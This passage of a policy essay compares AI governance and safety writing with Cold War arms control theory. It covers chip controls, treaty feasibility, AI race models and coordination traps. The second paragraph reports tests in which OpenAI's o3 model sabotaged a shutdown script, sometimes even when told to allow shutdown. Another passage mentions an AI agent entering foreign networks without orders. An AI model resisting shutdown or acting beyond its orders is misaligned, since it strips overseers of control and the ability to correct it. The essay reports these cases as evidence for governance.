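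They do have a good answer to part of this. Export controls that leak still slow China down, whereas a treaty that one side breaks restrains only the other side. Much therefore depends on whether the honest side can discover cheating and respond. In one of their own examples, Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles, other governments knew about the violations and chose to do nothing. This is a strong reason to agree beforehand on what happens after a breach, but it does not show that inspection is impossible.

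Denying chips to China also does nothing to prevent an American developer from losing control of its own model. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 7 of 100 runs when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI needs controlling, but then recommend that the United States move as quickly as possible.

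### Narrow limits and scarce chips

Scharre and Lamberth, writing for CNAS, accept much of the premise but reach a different conclusion. They observe that governments in the late nineteenth century could not have agreed on "no industrialization", and that "no AI" would be just as impractical today. But those governments did try to limit particular products of industry, including exploding bullets, poison gas and submarines, and some of the limits held.

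CNAS explains the difference by whether a limit is desirable and whether it is feasible. A limit is desirable if the weapon's harm seems to outweigh its military value. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can follow it, rivals can see whether they do, and only a few countries have to agree. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently did well partly because it still let armies dazzle an enemy temporarily. It also defined the weapon by its purpose, so it covers new designs. The 1899 Hague ban, by contrast, covered gas only in projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released it from canisters.

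The ability to follow a rule deserves more attention in AI than it usually gets. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI agent that broke into a foreign network without orders could similarly end a limit on cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have kept a promise about Medicare's computers in June because it did not know what its own agent was doing.

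Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with any rule about a weapon's software, since its owner can install an update after they leave. Scharre and Lamberth therefore prefer rules about what a rival can see. Governments worried about swarms of intelligent drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones.

| Possible limit | Military value given up | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
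| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Little | No |
| Rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels | Little | Yes, at sea |
| No small armed drones, with or without AI | A great deal | Partly, because they are easy to hide |
| No AI attacks on hospitals or power grids | Some | Only afterwards, and the attacker may be hard to identify |

Only the rules for ships do well on both counts. They are worth having, but they have little to do with the dangers that AI safety writing is mostly about, such as a company losing control of a model that no army has used.

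Controlling chips offers a way to address those dangers, because chips are physical objects and only a few countries make the equipment that produces the best ones. Lamberth and Scharre add that a limit on chips can work even if some get through. If a leading training run needs 30,000 chips and smugglers deliver 500 a month, a cheater needs five years to collect enough. Renting chips abroad is a more serious loophole, because the customer does not have to smuggle anything. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

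Washington has not decided what its chip controls are for. On 20 November President Trump said he wanted China to get only older chips and would not mind if it got none, and he also confirmed talks on a broader agreement with Beijing (The News International, *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*, 2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between using the controls to bargain and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

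Using the controls to hold China back can weaken them as a basis for arms control. CNAS warned in 2022 that countries cut off from a vital technology work harder to produce their own. Once China can make enough advanced chips, the United States will no longer be able to limit its supply, and inspectors will have to count the chips made in Chinese factories too. If the half-life of five to ten years is right, Washington has limited time to trade its advantage for an agreement, and it will have less to offer if it makes concessions on chips for the sake of ordinary trade.

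## What AI safety writing borrowed, reinvented and missed

Some writers on AI know the Cold War strategists well, while others have worked out similar ideas without mentioning them. A missing citation is weak evidence that a writer neglected the older work, because ideas also spread through lectures, textbooks and conversation. Hardly anyone who mentions the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cites its inventors. To judge fairly, we have to look at how the writer used the idea.

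| Case | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Borrowed with citation | A work names the older source and uses its reasoning |
| Borrowed in name only | A work uses the older term but leaves out the problem it was meant to solve |
| Reinvented | A work repeats the older reasoning without naming a source, and its authors probably did not learn it from one |
| Absent | Neither the term nor the reasoning appears in works where it would be useful |

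Reinvention is harder to establish than borrowing or omission, because it depends on what the writers had read. The term "Schelling fence" is a fairly clear case of borrowing in name only, since Gandhi, in the example used to explain it, has no opponent to bargain with.

### A reading list and 43 studies

In May 2018 Remco Zwetsloot ran a two-week research camp at Yale on arms control and arms races in AI. The resulting reading list, Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018), is strong evidence that AI safety researchers did not neglect Cold War arms control theory. It recommends Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* as the best introduction to the strategic side of the subject, and assigns the book's chapters on inspection and on regulating an agreement. It also lists three other works by Schelling and several by Jervis. One section covers the intellectual history of arms control and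 includes Sims's account of the years up to 1960, but the syllabus does not mention Osgood.

A reading list doesn't show whether anyone read the works on it. Zwetsloot also remarked that people had not yet thought much about arms control and AI together, and that none of the early papers on an AI race went very deep. Still, anyone who entered the field through this list would have encountered Schelling as a theorist of arms control, not only as the source of a phrase.

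Seven years later, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviewed research that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then checked the reference lists of what she found for more. She kept 43 works that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

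Hatz sorts the studies into four problem areas. Some deal with the first years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time for safety research at the end. Others deal with international security. Jeffrey Ding, for instance, found that American cooperation with rivals on nuclear safety required more trust when the technology was more complex. A third group considers international institutions and agreements. The rest look at safety rules within a country, including the principle that developers should have to show that their risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do.

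Her main finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It offers concepts for describing a rivalry, warnings about what failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is both a warning and a precedent. It failed partly because Moscow thought it would preserve American dominance, but it showed that a great power could seriously propose giving up a monopoly.

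Hatz does not mention the 1960s strategists Schelling, Halperin or Osgood, nor does she mention tacit bargaining or hotlines. She cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI, and three on norms, transparency and confidence-building. The earliest studies often focused on the 1940s, while recent ones more often focus on the IAEA and later treaties. The test moratorium of 1958 and the informal steps of 1963 fall between those periods.

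Her method explains part of this imbalance. Her example search terms include "IAEA", "CERN" and "nonproliferation", but not "hotline" or "confidence-building". She does not cite Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 proposals or the report of the 2023 workshop that OpenAI helped to run, so her review undercounts work on informal measures. She also excluded studies that only argued for extending existing agreements to military AI. The review does not name Schelling, so we cannot tell from it whether the 43 studies cite him. But "arms control" was one of her search terms, so a substantial study of tacit bargaining over AI would probably have turned up, and the absence of one is modest evidence of a real gap.

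### An arms race in seven references

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. It called the race an arms race, but none of its seven references is about arms races or the Cold War.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

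Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

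*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

The authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
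| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in these examples. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes it more likely too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions. However, at low enmity and a smaller *μ*, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

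Economists studying research races in the 1980s had already found that firms compete harder when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues' recommendations also resemble arms control, since they include building trust between nations, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. A LessWrong contributor who announced the paper expected that somebody had built similar models of nuclear risk but knew of none. The contributor asked readers for the closest work they could think of, and one suggested a model of bank runs.

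The paper's first readers were therefore unsure where its ideas came from, but its authors may not have been. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already written together about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors and progress speeds up greatly. In 2009, Shulman had presented a paper called "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". He evidently knew that arms control was relevant, so the short reference list is poor evidence of ignorance.

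The result about information is more original, and it conflicts less than it seems to with the strategists' view that rivals should know more about each other. Teams in the model learn about capabilities, while advance notice of a military exercise is meant to show intentions. The teams also cannot use what they learn to negotiate or to check a promise. The effect of information also depends on what they find out. When American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles in 1961, it discovered a wide gap, and in the model a leader with a wide enough lead takes full precautions.

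The model therefore adds a useful distinction to the theory of confidence-building. A company could reassure a competitor by publishing how it tests its AI systems or what would make it stop, but publishing a ranking that puts the competitor 3 percent behind could make both of them hurry.

### Moloch and the fish farmers

On LessWrong and similar forums, people often discuss races under the name "Moloch". The name comes from the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), which takes it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander asks how a system that everybody hates can survive, and answers that competition can force each participant to sacrifice something that all of them value. He calls this a multipolar trap. His examples include the prisoner's dilemma, the arms race and the dollar auction, in which bidders can pay far more than a dollar for a dollar bill.

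None of this was new to game theorists. Two mathematicians at RAND devised the game behind the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and the economist Martin Shubik published the dollar auction in 1971 as a model of escalation. Alexander introduces both games without naming their inventors, which is normal for such familiar examples. He gave an old idea a memorable name, and others then wrote about it under that name. For a formal treatment, the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, recommends *Inadequate Equilibria*, by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Readers who follow that advice can learn a good deal about such traps without encountering the work of people who spent their careers studying how to escape them.

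Alexander's longest example shows what such a reader might miss. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A $300-a-month filter stops a farm's waste. If nobody uses a filter, nobody earns anything, and if everybody does, each farm earns $700. But any one farmer can gain $299 a month by switching off his filter, so an agreement to use filters fails.

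| Farms using filters | Each user earns | Each non-user earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $700 | – |
| 600 | $300 | $600 |
| 301 | $1 | $301 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

Schelling studied this kind of choice in a 1973 essay about why hockey players went without helmets. He asked how many people have to cooperate before they are better off than if nobody did, even while everyone else takes advantage of them. For the fish farms the answer is 301. A pact of 500 farms would earn each member $200, while each of the other 500 would earn $500 for doing nothing. Members would still be tempted to leave, so the pact would need a penalty, or a rule that it ends if anyone leaves. But it would not need all thousand farmers, so one farmer could not block it by refusing to join.

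The same question matters for AI. A pact to delay training or share the cost of safety tests might be worthwhile for three or four leading developers even if a dozen others stayed out, depending on how fast the outsiders would catch up and how much harm they could do. Researchers can try to estimate how many members a pact needs, whereas insisting that everyone must stop at once can make a pact seem hopeless.

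Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume complete selfishness, and that 95 percent selfishness would change its conclusions. If 95 percent selfishness means that each farmer values a dollar for somebody else at five cents, the objection fails in the fish example. A filter costs a farmer $299 and brings the other 999 farms $999, which he would count as about $50. He would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents for the filter to be worthwhile.

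The essay also treats arms races mainly as waste. In a passage quoted in *Book Notes*, Alexander observes that large countries spend 5 to 30 percent of their budgets on defence, which in the absence of war only takes money from other uses. Saving money was only one of Schelling and Halperin's three aims. Someone concerned only with waste would welcome any cut, including one that left both sides with a few vulnerable missiles.

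Alexander counts coordination among the forces that hold such traps in check, but he expects technology to weaken it. His best hope is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that stands above the competition and looks after human values. *A Brief Chat on World Government* takes up this proposal and suggests a world government as the next best thing. Arms control theory assumes that no such authority exists and studies what rivals can do in the meantime. Those options are easy to overlook if the only choices considered are a trap and a ruler who abolishes it.

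### Five factors from 1978

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies may underinvest in safety because each fears falling behind, even if all would prefer a safer industry. Markets and lawsuits correct this problem less well than in older industries, because consumers cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

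Their analysis uses a table like the ones for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it alone cooperates, *c* when it alone defects and *d* when both defect, and let *p* be the chance that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is then the better choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

They derive five factors that favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain (*a*), less exposure for a company that cooperates alone (a higher *b*), less advantage from exploiting others (a lower *c*) and a worse outcome when everyone defects (a lower *d*).

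Jervis gave the same five factors in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", one of the best-known works on the subject. Askell and colleagues do not cite it and may have reinvented his list, but the evidence is mixed. Zwetsloot's reading list includes Jervis's article, and in the list he thanks Brundage for recommendations. Askell and colleagues also cite two books by Schelling, Axelrod's work on repeated games and Andrew Kydd's study of trust between states, any of which could have led them to similar reasoning. The inequality contains only five quantities, so anyone who asks how to make it hold will arrive at the same list. The paper is better described as borrowing from game theory with citation, and its main contribution is working out what the five factors mean for companies.

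Askell and colleagues suggest that developers take turns opening their work to scrutiny, a little further each time, because this reduces the temptation to defect at any one stage. They give no source. The idea resembles Osgood's, but Schelling also explained it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which they cite for something else. He imagined two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first. If they split the sum into a hundred payments of $10,000 and take turns, neither ever risks more than $10,000. The paper's reference list doesn't show whether Askell and colleagues had this passage in mind.

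Alex Ray's *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* borrows openly from Jervis's article, which asks whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell an offensive force from a defensive one. Ray replaces attack with work on AI capabilities and defence with work on safety. The most dangerous case is when capabilities bring the advantage and outsiders cannot tell which kind of work an organisation is doing, and Ray thinks AI is in that position. The easiest case is when safety brings the advantage and is visible from outside.

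Ray concedes that the analogy fits poorly in several places and calls it "not really a valuable strategic insight". Substituting safety for defence is weak because a safe model doesn't protect a company from a competitor's unsafe one the way good defences protect a country from its neighbour's army. The question about visibility is more valuable than Ray suggests, and Vaynman and Volpe later built much of their work on dual-use technology around a similar one.

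### How much of the toolkit crossed over

Applied to each tool separately, the four cases give a patchwork.

| Tool | Use in AI safety writing |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Borrowed openly, as in MAIM |
| Verification | Borrowed with citation, in detail |
| Hotlines and confidence-building measures | Borrowed openly, especially since 2021 |
| Costly signals | Borrowed with citation in recent work on reassurance |
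| Focal points | Mostly borrowed in name only |
| Models of a race | Partly borrowed from game theory, partly worked out afresh |
| Osgood's GRIT | Nearly absent, though some advice resembles it |

AI safety writing did draw on parts of the Cold War toolkit. The tools that carried over best were those that governments had turned into institutions, such as inspection systems and hotlines, which left treaties and records for researchers to study. Tacit bargaining and one-sided initiatives left less to study, so researchers looking for a model to copy will find an agency more easily than an unwritten understanding.

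A proposal can borrow openly from arms control theory and still misapply it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction but depends on striking first. This kind of mistake may do more harm than rediscovering an idea without crediting it, because the familiar name gives the proposal unearned authority.

### The case for starting afresh

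A political scientist who joined an online discussion about controlling a dangerous AI complained that the other participants kept writing "we". The commenter said that politics always includes "them", and that even one country has several security agencies that keep secrets from each other and compete for money. This criticism is more about leaving out politics than about failing to cite earlier work. It applies to the 2013 race model, in which each team is a single calculating player, and to Schelling's simpler models.

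There are good reasons to start afresh. A correct derivation is just as good if someone else did it first, and working through a small model can be quicker than finding an old one. The old theory also fits AI badly in places. Zwetsloot points out in his reading list that most theories of arms races assume weapons take money away from other things a government wants, while spending on AI may earn money. Writers who began with theories about missiles might have carried that assumption over without noticing. Someone trained to treat openness as a remedy might also have found it harder to discover that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

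This defence is stronger for descriptions of races than for advice on stopping them. The table behind the prisoner's dilemma is easy to rediscover, but advice on getting out of a race came from experiments, negotiations and failures, and can't be derived from the table. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up step by step, but do not say what the first company to do so should do if its competitors ignore it, how long it should continue, or what it should keep back in case they exploit it. Osgood had answers to all three questions, and psychologists had tested some of them.

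It is much harder to show that the gap changed anything companies did. Given competition law, Anthropic and OpenAI might have handled their 2026 delays the same way even if they had read Osgood's book. The loss is clearer in the research, where researchers still list some of the questions he tried to answer as open.
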